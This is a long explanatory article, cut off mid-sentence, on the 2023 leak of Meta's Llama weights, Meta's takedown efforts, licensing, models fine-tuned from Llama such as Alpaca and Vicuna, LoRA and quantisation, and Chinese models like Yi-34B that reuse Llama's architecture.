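# What Meta's Llama weights enabled: the 2023 leak, fine-tuned models and military reuse

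## Llama 1, the March 2023 leak and Meta's attempts to stop the copying

Llama is a family of large language models, programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, released it in several versions between 2023 and 2025. Meta announced the first version, Llama 1, on 24 February 2023 and offered the trained model to researchers who applied for it. A week later the model leaked, and anyone could download it. Meta put the later versions online itself, and the people who built on them included university groups, hobbyists, start-ups and researchers linked to China's armed forces.

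Meta has since replaced Llama in its own products with Muse Spark and has not decided whether to keep giving models away. In August 2026 it released a new downloadable model and promised more, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). Three weeks later it would not say whether Muse Spark 1.3 would also be downloadable, according to Constantin's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

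### What the holder of a weights file can do

A language model consists of an architecture, which fixes how the layers of the network connect, and a very long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them until the network predicts text well. The first and by far the most expensive stage of training, pretraining, uses an enormous body of text. The trained weights are saved as an ordinary computer file. The largest Llama 1 model has about 65 billion weights, which at two bytes each take up roughly 130 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a cheap external drive.

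Anyone with that file and a suitable computer can run the model offline, as often as they like, with no one monitoring their prompts. They can also copy it or fine-tune it, which means training the finished model a little further on a much smaller dataset. They can do all this without the developer's consent or knowledge. The file does not include the training text, so its holder cannot repeat the pretraining, but has little need to.

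An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its data, code or licence are open. With a service such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, by contrast, the company keeps the weights on its own computers, and customers send text to them and get text back. The company can keep logs, refuse requests, close accounts or withdraw the model. Akerman, a US law firm, warned clients in 2026 about methods for stripping safeguards out of models. It said that users cannot modify protections that run on a company's servers, but that anyone with a model's weights can modify its protections.

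### The model and its licence

Llama 1 came in four sizes. Earlier research on getting the best model from a fixed training budget had recommended training a 10-billion-parameter model on about 200 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one). *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) explains that Meta's team cared more about the cost of running the model after training, so they trained small models on far more text than that. The smallest was still improving after a trillion tokens.

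| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training text (trillions of tokens) | Computing time (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 6.7 | 1.0 | 82,432 |
| 13B | 13.0 | 1.0 | 135,168 |
| 33B | 32.5 | 1.4 | 530,432 |
| 65B | 65.2 | 1.4 | 1,022,362 |

A GPU-hour is one hour's work by one graphics processor, the kind of chip that trains these models. The 65B run used 2,048 of these chips for about 21 days. At $2 per GPU-hour, a common price among hobbyists that March, that run would cost about $2 million and all four final runs about $3.5 million. Meta spent more than that, because the whole project used more than three times as much electricity as the final runs, by the paper's energy estimates. That would put the computing bill nearer $12 million, excluding salaries.

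The training text was all publicly available. Web pages made up 82% of it, and the rest was computer code, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and answers from the Stack Exchange sites. The 13B model ran on a single GPU and beat GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, on most benchmarks. Its small size mattered after the leak, because few of the people who downloaded the weights could have used a 175-billion-parameter model.

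Meta had already published the paper and the code for running the model, and restricted only the weights. Meta (2023) announced that it would grant access "on a case-by-case basis" to researchers in academia, government, civil society and industry, under a non-commercial licence meant to "prevent misuse". The *LLaMA LICENSE AGREEMENT* allowed only non-commercial research. The permission applied only to the recipient, and Meta could end it at any time.

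The licence prohibited use for "military purposes", nuclear technology, surveillance and biometric processing. The ban also covered modified versions of the model and any data it produced. Under the licence, using the software counted as accepting the terms, so Meta could argue that they bound people who had never applied for access. To enforce them, though, Meta would have to find those people and a court with jurisdiction over them.

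### The leak

On Friday 3 March a user of 4chan, an anonymous message board, posted a torrent of the files, which let people who were downloading them pass pieces directly to one another. According to Analytics India Magazine, the post appeared in a thread where people tried out role-playing chatbots. The same day somebody opened a pull request, a proposal to change a project's files, on Meta's Llama page on the code-sharing site GitHub. The request, titled "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently", put the torrent link beside Meta's application form. A second request the next day added links to copies on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models.

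Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who writes on GitHub as shawwn, gave the fullest account of the following hours. Presser had started downloading the torrent, saw that it would take more than 16 hours, and found in the files that had already arrived the download link Meta had sent to the approved applicant. The leaker had left it in by accident, and it still worked. Presser downloaded the model from Meta's servers in about half an hour and told everyone. Meta shut off the link within two hours. Presser then took ninety minutes to copy all the files to a storage service that doesn't charge for downloads and point a small script, llama-dl, at the copy.

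Meta then turned to legal notices. On 6 March it asked Hugging Face to remove the copies there, and Hugging Face complied. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quoted a notice that called one upload "an unauthorized distribution of Meta Properties". Vice took the notice to be GitHub's, but Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, had made it public and also warned users against uploading the weights. On 20 March a contractor acting for Meta sent GitHub a notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the US law that shields websites from liability if they promptly remove material when a copyright owner complains. Meta (2023) named llama-dl, a download script that contained no weights, and asserted that most copies of the project infringed to the same extent. The lack of weights is presumably why Meta complained of "facilitating the downloading"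 as well as hosting. GitHub applied the notice to the project's whole network of 403 repositories the next day.

Takedown notices work against companies that can be located and have something to lose, but no such company stands behind a torrent. Each removal left every other copy in place, and anyone who had one could upload it again. Meta's quickest success was shutting off its own link, because the files were still coming from its own machines, but that worked only until Presser had made a mirror.

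Meta's legal claim to the weights was also doubtful. Copyright protects original expression by human authors, but an optimisation program computes a model's weights, and no engineer could say why a given number is what it is. Critics concluded that weights are closer to a table of measurements, or to a machine part, than to a book. Meta's side could reply that people chose the data, the design and the training settings, and that the weights embody those choices. No court had decided the matter in March 2023. Meta's position was also awkward because it was claiming exclusive rights in numbers computed partly from Books3, a collection that Shawn Presser had compiled and that included in-copyright books.

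GitHub complied with Meta's takedown notice, but the removal could still be challenged. GitHub publishes the notices it receives. According to its *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, a user who disputes a notice can file a counter-notice, and GitHub then restores the material in 10 to 14 days unless the owner goes to court. A counter-notice would therefore have forced Meta either to litigate an untested legal question or to let llama-dl come back.

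### Meta's statement and the senators' letter

Meta did not deny the leak. It told reporters that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and that it still believed its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness.

On 6 June two US senators, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, sent Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, nine questions to answer by 15 June (Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, 2023). They asked what risk assessment Meta had made of the weights spreading beyond approved researchers, how many people it had approved and how it had vetted them, and what it had done since to track misuse. They also asked why it had not offered access through a service it controlled, whether it had rules for deciding when to keep a model private, and whether it had trained the model on data from Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp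 users.

The letter accused Meta of releasing Llama without any meaningful risk assessment. The published record mostly supports this. Touvron and colleagues tested the model for toxic language, social bias and truthfulness, but conceded that such tests were "not sufficient to fully understand the risks". They reported no test of whether the model would help with fraud or malware. The senators also complained that Llama would write a letter asking for money in the name of someone's son, while ChatGPT refused. Llama 1 was a raw text predictor that lacked the later training that teaches a chatbot to decline requests, so it had no built-in refusals for users to remove.

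Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, but at a staff meeting that week he reaffirmed Meta's commitment to "an open science-based approach to AI research". No reply to the nine questions appears to be public. Meta may have replied privately, since companies' answers to members of Congress are not always made public, as The Citizens' *Zuckerberg’s Failure to Respond to Congressional Questions* (2024) points out.

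### Predicted harms and documented ones

Most of the early warnings were about spam and fraud. Jeffrey Ladish, a security researcher quoted in The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*, expected a wave of personalised spam and phishing. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* described spam and disinformation as "eminently possible". It also included a sharper criticism from Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, who said Meta had ended up in the worst position of all, with a model still fairly closed to the general public but open to every malicious actor who looked for it.

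Others doubted the forecast from the start. Vipul Ved Prakash, who ran a project to build an open copy of Llama's training data and had earlier helped create a widely used spam filter, told VentureBeat that spammers had much cheaper ways to write their messages. Christopher Manning, director of Stanford's AI laboratory, accepted that people could use Llama for spam or disinformation but judged the risk acceptable. He noted that a government-backed institute in the United Arab Emirates had just released a better model, so holding Llama back would have changed little. Prakash had an interest in the outcome, but his point about cost is a good one, at least for bulk spam. It is weaker for targeted fraud, where a convincing message is worth paying for.

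The misuse documented in the first months was fairly small. *Runaway LLaMA*, a report in the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, described a chatbot that a 4chan user had built on the 13B model and that others prompted into hate speech. Its maker said the copy of the model was a legitimate download, so the chatbot may not have depended on the leak. The senators gave two examples, neither of them a crime. Some people were using Llama to write Tinder profiles and messages, and Stanford researchers had taken down the public demonstration of Alpaca, a chatbot fine-tuned from Llama, after it gave false answers. Siegel (2023), in *‘RedPilled AI’*, took a darker view and described language models on 4chan as a new weapon for online radicalisation.

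It is hard to say how reassuring this is, because text from a model running on someone's own computer carries no label and leaves no log with Meta. A fraudster who used Llama would probably never be identified as a Llama user. The clearest later case of use against Meta's terms was military, a category the senators had not listed. Heise's *Metas Llama is used for military purposes* relayed Reuters' finding that researchers close to China's People's Liberation Army had built tools on Llama, including ChatBIT.

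In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, published a report on models with widely available weights. The NTIA examined marginal risk, meaning the harm that open weights add beyond what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions later. It advised the government to monitor the models and be ready to act.

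Since then, removing the safeguards from open-weight models has become much easier. The number of models on Hugging Face that uploaders have modified to remove refusals has grown about tenfold since 2024, according to a US counterterrorism research centre's count reported by PureSource News. This count of files gives some indication of supply and demand but does not measure harm.

### Llama 2

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, six weeks after the senators' letter, and this time it did not vet applicants for research credentials. Anyone who accepted the terms could get the weights, in sizes up to 70 billion parameters, and use them commercially. Zuckerberg said in the announcement, "Open source drives innovation". Fortune (2023) contrasted this statement with a more restrictive clause in the terms.

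Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) required a company to get a separate licence, which Meta could refuse, if its products had more than 700 million monthly users in the calendar month before the release. Because only June 2023 counted, the rule covered Meta's largest existing rivals but not a start-up that passed 700 million users in 2025. The agreement also forbade using Llama 2 or its output to improve any other large language model, except Llama 2's derivatives.

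The ban on military use remained but moved to the acceptable use policy, a list of forbidden uses incorporated into the licence. The policy prohibited military and warfare applications, nuclear industries and espionage. Mobile World Live described the same prohibitions as still in force in November 2024. Because of restrictions like these, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, disputes Meta's description of Llama as open source. Meta may terminate the licence of anyone who breaks the rules, and that user must then delete the model, but Meta cannot check that they have.

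## Alpaca and the models fine-tuned from Llama

Llama 1 could continue a text but was bad at following instructions. A user who typed "Write me a poem about pandas!" might get more requests back instead of a poem. Typing the opening of a document for the model to continue, such as "Here is a poem about pandas:", worked better. Willison (2023), in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, called this limitation "an enormous usability problem".

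OpenAI had already trained GPT-3 to follow instructions by fine-tuning it on instructions paired with good answers. On 13 March 2023, ten days after the leak, five doctoral students and three faculty members at Stanford announced Alpaca, a version of the smallest Llama model that they had fine-tuned in the same way for less than $600.

### How Stanford made Alpaca

Writing thousands of instructions and answers by hand is slow, so Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, in *Alpaca*, used an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, to generate them. They started from 175 pairs that other researchers had written by hand for an earlier method, self-instruct. Each request to the model contained a list of rules (vary the verbs, keep answers under 100 words), three examples drawn at random from the 175, and an instruction to continue from the examples up to 20 tasks. Generating tasks in batches reduced the cost,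 and the team produced 52,000 different instructions, each with an answer, for under $500.

The team then fine-tuned Llama 7B to give the same answers. Training made three passes through the data in batches of 128, adjusting the weights about 1,200 times. It took three hours on eight A100 GPUs, which cost less than $100 to rent. This method, called distillation, trains one model on another's outputs, so the team could use it with Llama's weights and without access to OpenAI's.

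Stanford's run used eight GPUs for three hours, or 24 GPU-hours. Meta reported 82,432 GPU-hours for pretraining the 7B model on the same kind of chip, about 3,400 times as many. At $2 per GPU-hour, Stanford's run would cost $48 and Meta's about $165,000. With the $500 for data included, Stanford paid about a three-hundredth of what Meta's run would cost, not counting what OpenAI had spent on text-davinci-003. The $600 covered only the last step in producing Alpaca, and Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of the faculty members, said in The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) that "much of the observed performance of Alpaca comes from LLaMA".

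The five students tested the model by comparing its answers with text-davinci-003's without knowing which was which. They preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. With 179 comparisons, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, so the test could not have detected a modest lead for either model. The prompts were mostly everyday writing tasks, such as emails and social media posts, where a fluent answer is usually a good one. Taori and colleagues reported that Alpaca seemed to make things up more often than text-davinci-003. In one example, it said the capital of Tanzania was Dar es Salaam, when it is Dodoma.

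The team put a demonstration of Alpaca online, filtered it with OpenAI's moderation service and added a hidden statistical watermark to the output. They took it down on 21 March, citing hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content filters". They did not cite the model's false answers, which the two senators later brought up. They had published examples of such answers at launch. The data and code stayed on GitHub, where more than 2,400 users had copied them by early April.

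### LoRA, quantisation and weight differences

Few hobbyists could have repeated Stanford's training run without changing it. Training all of a 7B model's weights takes about 112 gigabytes of GPU memory, according to an estimate in Alpaca's documentation (reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software), and the largest A100 GPU has 80. For each weight, the GPU has to hold four numbers of four bytes each: the weight itself, the direction to move it, and two running averages that steady the training.

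Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, had developed it at Microsoft for GPT-3. A language model consists largely of weight matrices, and many of those in Llama 7B have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every one. LoRA leaves the matrix W as it is and replaces it in the calculation with

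W + BA

where B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Multiplied together, B and A give a matrix of the same shape as W, so the two can be added. Training adjusts only B and A, which contain 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers between them, one for every 256 in W. The 8 is the rank, and *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses the same value for matrices of this size. B starts out as all zeros, so the model behaves at first exactly as it did before.

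BA can only represent fairly simple changes to W, but Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a trained model to a new task needs only simple changes. In their experiments, LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning or better. Applying it at rank 8 to two matrices in each of Llama 7B's 32 layers means training about 4.2 million numbers, or 0.06% of the model, which fit in a file of about 8 megabytes.

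According to Stanford's documentation, training with LoRA needed about 28 gigabytes of memory. Within a day of the announcement, Eric J. Wang, a Stanford graduate, posted *Alpaca-LoRA* (2023), which reproduced the training in under five hours on one RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. That card has only 24 gigabytes, so Wang's code also stored the frozen Llama weights at lower precision.

Storing weights at lower precision is called quantisation. Meta's files used 16 bits per weight, so seven billion weights took up about 14 gigabytes; at 4 bits they take up about 3.5. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so a typical program divides the weights into small blocks, saves a scale for each block and rounds every weight to the nearest of 16 steps on that scale. The scales also take up space, and in practice the 4-bit file was about 4 gigabytes. A free program called llama.cpp could run it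 on an ordinary laptop and, very slowly, on a phone or a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist computer the size of a bank card. Rounding makes the model somewhat less accurate. Willison pointed out that Stanford had probably tested the full-size model, and that nobody had yet properly compared it with the 4-bit version.

Quantisation and LoRA can also be combined. Hartford, in *Fine-tuning Alpaca 30b 4-bit on consumer hardware*, looked for the most powerful AI that would fit on a 4090 graphics card and chose the second-largest Llama, which has 32.5 billion weights. Storing those weights takes 65 gigabytes at 16 bits each but only about 16 gigabytes at 4 bits, which leaves room on the card for LoRA's additions.

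The remaining obstacle was Meta's licence, which did not let recipients pass Llama on. Publishing a fine-tuned model would have meant passing on most of Llama. Several teams therefore subtracted Meta's weights from their own, number by number, and published only the difference. The difference is useless on its own, but anyone with the original files can add it to Meta's weights to recover the fine-tuned model. The chatbot Vicuna was released this way "to comply with the LLaMA model license", according to FastChat, its code project. Stanford published Alpaca's weights the same way. A LoRA file has a similar advantage, since it contains B and A but none of Meta's weights.

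Users could apply the difference to a copy of Llama from the torrent just as well as to one from Meta. The European Open Source AI Index noted, in its entry on a later model released as a difference, that a leaked version of Llama was "in wide circulation". In June 2023 Vicuna's developers stopped releasing differences and published complete weights for a new version, though it was still built on Llama 1.

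### Vicuna and its 90%

Vicuna came out on 30 March 2023. Its developers, mostly students at UC Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and UC San Diego, fine-tuned Llama 13B on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT. These were real exchanges with follow-up questions, whereas each of Alpaca's examples was a single request and reply. The data cost almost nothing because ChatGPT's users had already produced it. Training took a day on eight A100 GPUs and cost about $300, according to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023).

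LMSYS, the group that developed Vicuna, announced that the model had reached "90%* ChatGPT quality". The asterisk pointed to a note that called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". The developers had used GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to write 80 questions in eight categories, including role play, estimation, coding and mathematics. They then gave GPT-4 pairs of answers, one from Vicuna and one from a rival, and had it score each answer out of 10, so a model could total at most 800.

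| Rival | Rival's total | Vicuna's total |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 13B | 513 | 694 |
| Alpaca 13B | 583 | 704 |
| Bard (Google) | 664 | 655.5 |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 |

The 90% figure comes from the last row, where 638 is 92% of 693. The evaluation instructions in an early copy of *FastChat* show that ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, so the comparison was with OpenAI's previous generation, not GPT-4.

The percentage is hard to interpret. Untuned Llama, which barely follows instructions, got 74% of Vicuna's total in LMSYS's comparison, so even a weak model scores far above zero. Vicuna's total also ranged from 638 to 704 depending on which rival GPT-4 was comparing it with, and that 66-point range is wider than the 55-point gap between Vicuna and ChatGPT. A fairer summary is that GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer at least as good as ChatGPT's on 45% of the questions. LMSYS also warned that GPT-4 was not very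 good at judging code and mathematics.

GPT-4 is a better judge of what people like than this might suggest. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), a larger follow-up by some of the same developers, found that strong models agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another, though people can prefer an answer that is wrong. Developers still commonly compared their models with Vicuna, as the makers of ChatBIT later did.

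### Ability or style

Two months after Vicuna appeared, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models like it had caught up with ChatGPT. The Berkeley group fine-tuned Llama 7B, Llama 13B and an older, smaller model on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, much of it from ShareGPT, the source of Vicuna's training data. About 70 paid raters then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated around 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

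The researchers then gave the models tests with definite right answers, and the advantage disappeared. For example, ChatGPT scored 31 on Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions that Wikipedia can answer.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After general ChatGPT conversations | After ChatGPT's answers to similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| Llama 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

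Fine-tuning on general conversations made both models worse at this. The models also did no better than untuned Llama on tests of coding or broad academic knowledge. Adding more conversations didn't improve their scores, but starting from a larger Llama did.

The models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, untuned Llama did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitation 81% of the time, nearly as often as ChatGPT did when asked again. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the imitation model explained a technical point in machine learning in ChatGPT's format, with an introduction, bullet points and a summary, but the explanation was completely wrong. A rater who doesn't know the subject and has a minute to decide will often miss such an error. The group also tried GPT-4 as a judge and found that its preferences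 were much the same as the raters', which further weakens Vicuna's 90% figure.

Gudibande and colleagues favour the explanation that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from pretraining, and that a little fine-tuning mostly teaches it how to present that knowledge. Hashimoto's remark about Alpaca also suggests this. Along with ChatGPT's style, the imitation models picked up some of its caution. They produced less toxic text than plain Llama because they had learned ChatGPT's habit of declining requests.

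The last column of the table shows an exception. Training on only 6,000 task-specific examples brought Llama 13B most of the way to ChatGPT's performance on that one task. So it was feasible in 2023 to copy a particular skill, though not ChatGPT as a whole, and someone with a narrow purpose may need only that skill. The researchers acknowledged that their methods were simple and that better ones might do more.

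In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller models on worked reasoning from its own model R1. One of them, built on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from another Chinese company, Alibaba, outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, cites this model as a case of one laboratory building on another's weights. The Qwen model had far better pretraining than Llama 1, so the result also fits the Berkeley group's view that the base model matters most.

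### Which of these models needed the leak

Alpaca probably did not use the leaked weights. Its developers were Stanford academics, the kind of applicants Meta intended to give access to. Taori and colleagues also wrote that they had asked Meta for guidance on releasing Alpaca's weights, which they would have been unlikely to do if they had used a pirated copy of Llama. But their announcement did not say how they had obtained Llama, and by then the torrent had been up for ten days. Vicuna's developers were also at universities and could have applied to Meta for access.

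The idea of fine-tuning Llama on instructions did not depend on the leak. In the original Llama paper, Touvron and colleagues had already reported that briefly fine-tuning the 65B model this way raised its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, from 63.4% to 68.9%. Douwe Kiela, a Stanford adjunct professor who used to work at Facebook, told The Stanford Daily that "the race was on" as soon as Llama came out.

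The commands in *alpaca lora*, a modified copy of Wang's project, load Llama from another user's account on Hugging Face, not from Meta. Some hobbyists may have had Meta's approval to use Llama, but it seems unlikely that Meta approved everyone who wanted to try out a new graphics card. Without unauthorised copies, most hobbyists could have read Stanford's code and data but not used them on Llama.

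Without the leak, hobbyists could have fine-tuned a different model. Stanford's training script also worked on OPT, an older Meta family whose smaller models anyone could download, though the result would have been a worse Alpaca if Hashimoto is right about the base model. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 without vetting researchers, so the leak brought the hobbyists' Llama models forward by four and a half months at most. It sped up open chatbots in general by even less, because the better model from the United Arab Emirates was already out by June.

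### Counting the derivatives

Llama no longer has the most derivatives of any model family. By the end of 2025, Alibaba's Qwen had more than 100,000 on Hugging Face, more than any Western family, according to Luong, who gives no number for Llama. Meta counted more than 85,000 Llama derivatives in December 2024. The two counts are a year apart and come from different sources, so the difference between them doesn't measure Qwen's lead.

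Both numbers are also imprecise. Hugging Face relies largely on uploaders to state which model they started from. In Luong's comparison of the most downloaded models, the derivatives include fine-tunes, fine-tunes of those fine-tunes, LoRA files, merges (which combine the weights of several models) and quantised copies. Someone who uploads one model at five levels of precision adds five to the total without any further training. The total also leaves out models that companies or armies fine-tune and keep on their own computers.

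The same problem affects comparisons between countries. Some trackers count every fine-tune as a separate model, and Luong warns that this can greatly inflate the total for China, whose developers have fine-tuned many Western models.

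## Chinese models that use Llama's architecture

A Chinese model can borrow from Llama without being one of its derivatives. Developers can borrow from an existing model by training its weights further, by copying its architecture and pretraining a new model from random weights, or by training a model on its outputs. One model can borrow in more than one way. Alpaca, for example, started from Llama's weights and was trained on OpenAI's outputs.

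Copying an architecture saves some design work but no computing, whereas starting from someone else's weights saves nearly the whole cost of pretraining. Meta's licence conditions apply to every model derived from its weights, but copyright does not protect an architecture that Meta has described in a paper, because it is an idea.

### Two renamed tensors

In early November 2023 the Beijing start-up 01.AI released Yi-34B, a model with 34 billion weights. The investor Kai-Fu Lee had founded the company that June, and a funding round led by Alibaba's cloud unit had valued it at $1 billion, according to TechNode.

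Eric Hartford, who had also written the guide to fine-tuning a large Llama on a gaming card, soon posted on Yi's Hugging Face page under the username ehartford. He wrote that Yi used "exactly Llama's architecture except for two tensors renamed", and asked 01.AI to use Llama's names for them. A tensor here is a block of weights in the model's file, which programs find by its name. Yi's files used "ln1" and "ln2" where Llama's used "input_layernorm" and "post_attention_layernorm", so software written for Llama could not load Yi without changes.

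Richard Lin, 01.AI's open source director, agreed and apologised. He said the team had renamed parts of the code during training experiments and forgotten to change them back, which he called "an oversight". Many people in the Chinese media suspected a cover-up. 01.AI denied any intention to mask the model's source, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits ‘oversight’ in changing name of AI model*. The two new names would have hidden little, since 01.AI had also published the code that defined the model and anyone could compare it with Llama's. But the company was slow to give credit. It told Chinese outlets that Yi's design was based on the proven structure of GPT, which is true of nearly every language model and doesn't answer the question about Llama.

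The thread then turned to Meta's licence. JosephusCheung pointed out that the Llama 2 licence covers Meta's code as well as its weights. He argued that if Yi ran on that code, it was either a derivative bound by Meta's terms or a breach of the rule against using Llama to improve other models. Hartford replied that the licence applied only to the trained weights, but the licence's definition of Llama 2 also lists code. A Hugging Face developer gave a better answer, saying that Hugging Face's own program for running Llama was not under Meta's licence, so Yi could use Llama's labels without accepting Meta's terms. JosephusCheung asked 01.AI directly in *Ownership of Yi model derivatives*, and the company replied that it had used Llama's architecture but that "Yi is not a derivative of Llama".

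### Who invented the components

On 21 February 2024 the New York Times presented Yi as an example of China's dependence on American technology. It reported that "some of the technology in 01.AI's system came from Llama" and that the company had built on it by "training its system with new data". This wording suggests that 01.AI had trained Llama further.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that makes open language models, published a rebuttal arguing that the newspaper had misread Hartford's request and that Llama 2 differs from earlier language models in only a few components, none of which Meta invented. All of them modify the transformer, the design that Google researchers published in 2017. Each layer has an attention step, in which a token takes in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward step, which processes each token separately.

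SwiGLU changes the feedforward step. The original version multiplies a token's vector x by one matrix, sets any negative results to zero and multiplies by a second matrix. SwiGLU uses three matrices:

W_down ( swish(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x )

Here swish is a smooth function that pushes negative numbers towards zero, and ⊙ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. The gate therefore scales each entry in the other list. Noam Shazeer of Google Brain published this design in 2020, and Google then used it in its PaLM models.

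Rotary position embeddings, or RoPE, encode the order of the tokens. They treat the numbers in a vector as pairs of coordinates and rotate each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Attention compares vectors by their dot product, which depends on the angle between them. The rotations change that angle according to the distance between two tokens, so the change is the same for positions 5 and 8 as for positions 105 and 108. Researchers at Zhuiyi Technology, a Chinese company, published the method in 2021, and EleutherAI helped to popularise it in the West.

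Pre-normalisation means that the network rescales its numbers to a standard size before each step. In the 2017 paper's design, the network rescales them after each step F, computing norm(x + F(x)). Pre-normalisation computes x + F(norm(x)), which gives x a direct path through the whole network and makes training more stable. OpenAI used this order in GPT-2 in 2019, and a group of Chinese academics and Microsoft researchers in Beijing published an analysis of it in 2020. The two tensors that 01.AI had renamed hold the weights for these rescaling steps.

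Grouped-query attention saves memory by having several attention heads share one set of keys and values. The heads run in parallel, and each normally stores its own key and value vectors for every earlier token. Yi-34B has 56 heads and 8 sets, so it stores a seventh as much. In 2019, Shazeer proposed sharing one set among all heads, and Google Research published the grouped version in 2023, shortly before Llama 2 came out.

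Meta did not release Llama's training data or training code, which are harder to reproduce than the architecture. Its Llama 2 paper described the data only as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources". 01.AI therefore had to build its own dataset and training code. According to its technical report, *Yi* (2024), the company assembled 3.1 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. Chinese web pages contained so much pornography and gambling content that simple rules could not clean them, so the team trained separate models to score pages for quality and safety.

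### What 01.AI gained from Llama

EleutherAI's history of the components is sound, but it understates what 01.AI got from Meta. Meta had spent millions of dollars finding out that the four techniques work together in a 70-billion-parameter model, which is more useful to know than that they exist. EleutherAI concedes that Llama 2 helped make grouped-query attention a standard choice. 01.AI did run its own architectural experiments, but it concluded in its report that a standard design needs little modification.

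The report also states that Yi's code "is based on LLaMA's implementation", a statement EleutherAI's rebuttal omits. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves a model's weights. Yi's peaked at 0.0003 for the 6-billion-parameter model and 0.00015 for the 34-billion-parameter model, the same values Meta had published for its smallest and largest Llama 1 models. Yi's developers may have copied Meta's values or just followed convention.

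Meta also disclosed more about its training data than the rebuttal implies. The Llama 1 paper described the training text in enough detail for others to attempt an open copy. That description would have helped 01.AI less with Chinese, since the text was mostly English.

The largest benefit of using Llama's architecture was probably access to existing software. By late 2023 volunteers had written programs to run, compress and fine-tune Llama, and all of them worked immediately with new models in the same format. 01.AI has acknowledged this benefit and credits Llama with reducing the work of building a model from scratch. EleutherAI similarly says that other developers are now at a disadvantage if they don't follow Meta's conventions.

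The Times was right that some of Yi's technology came from Llama, if "technology" means code, design choices and tools. But it was misleading to suggest that 01.AI had taken Meta's model and trained it on new data.

### Chinese models that started from Llama's weights

In the spring of 2023, Chinese developers set out to improve Llama's poor Chinese with a project called Chinese-LLaMA-Alpaca. Llama 1's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens included few Chinese characters, so the model had to represent many characters with several tokens each. The developers added about 20,000 Chinese tokens, continued pretraining on Chinese text using LoRA, and then fine-tuned the model on instructions. Like the Alpaca and Vicuna teams, they published only their additions.

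DeepSeek has used both Llama's architecture and its weights. Its first general-purpose models, released in late 2023, closely followed Llama's layer design, but DeepSeek trained them from scratch. The largest had 95 layers, compared with 80 in Llama 2 70B. In January 2025, DeepSeek released two R1-Distill-Llama models, which it made by fine-tuning Meta's weights on about 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's larger models. Most of these examples were reasoning written by R1.

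| Model | Starting weights | Architecture | Trained on outputs of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Llama 1 | Llama | text-davinci-003 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-Alpaca | Llama 1 | Llama, larger vocabulary | OpenAI models |
| Yi-34B | Random | Llama | None reported |
| R1-Distill-Llama | Llama 3.1 and 3.3 | Llama | DeepSeek's own models |

The entry for Yi's outputs relies on 01.AI's word. Its report says that engineers wrote and checked fewer than 10,000 conversations for fine-tuning.

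### Comparing weights

The claim that 01.AI trained Yi from scratch is easier to check, because a model's weights keep traces of the random numbers it started from. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) showed how to detect these traces.

Each feedforward layer in Llama 7B has 11,008 hidden units, and their order is arbitrary. Shuffling the units and reordering the weight matrices to match would not change the model's answers. There is therefore no reason to expect similar units to be in the same positions in two models trained from different random starting weights. Fine-tuning, however, changes each unit slightly without moving it.

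The test takes one layer from each model and pairs every unit in the first with a unit in the second, choosing the pairs that make the weights most alike overall. It then checks whether units tend to be paired with the unit in the same position, using Spearman's rank correlation:

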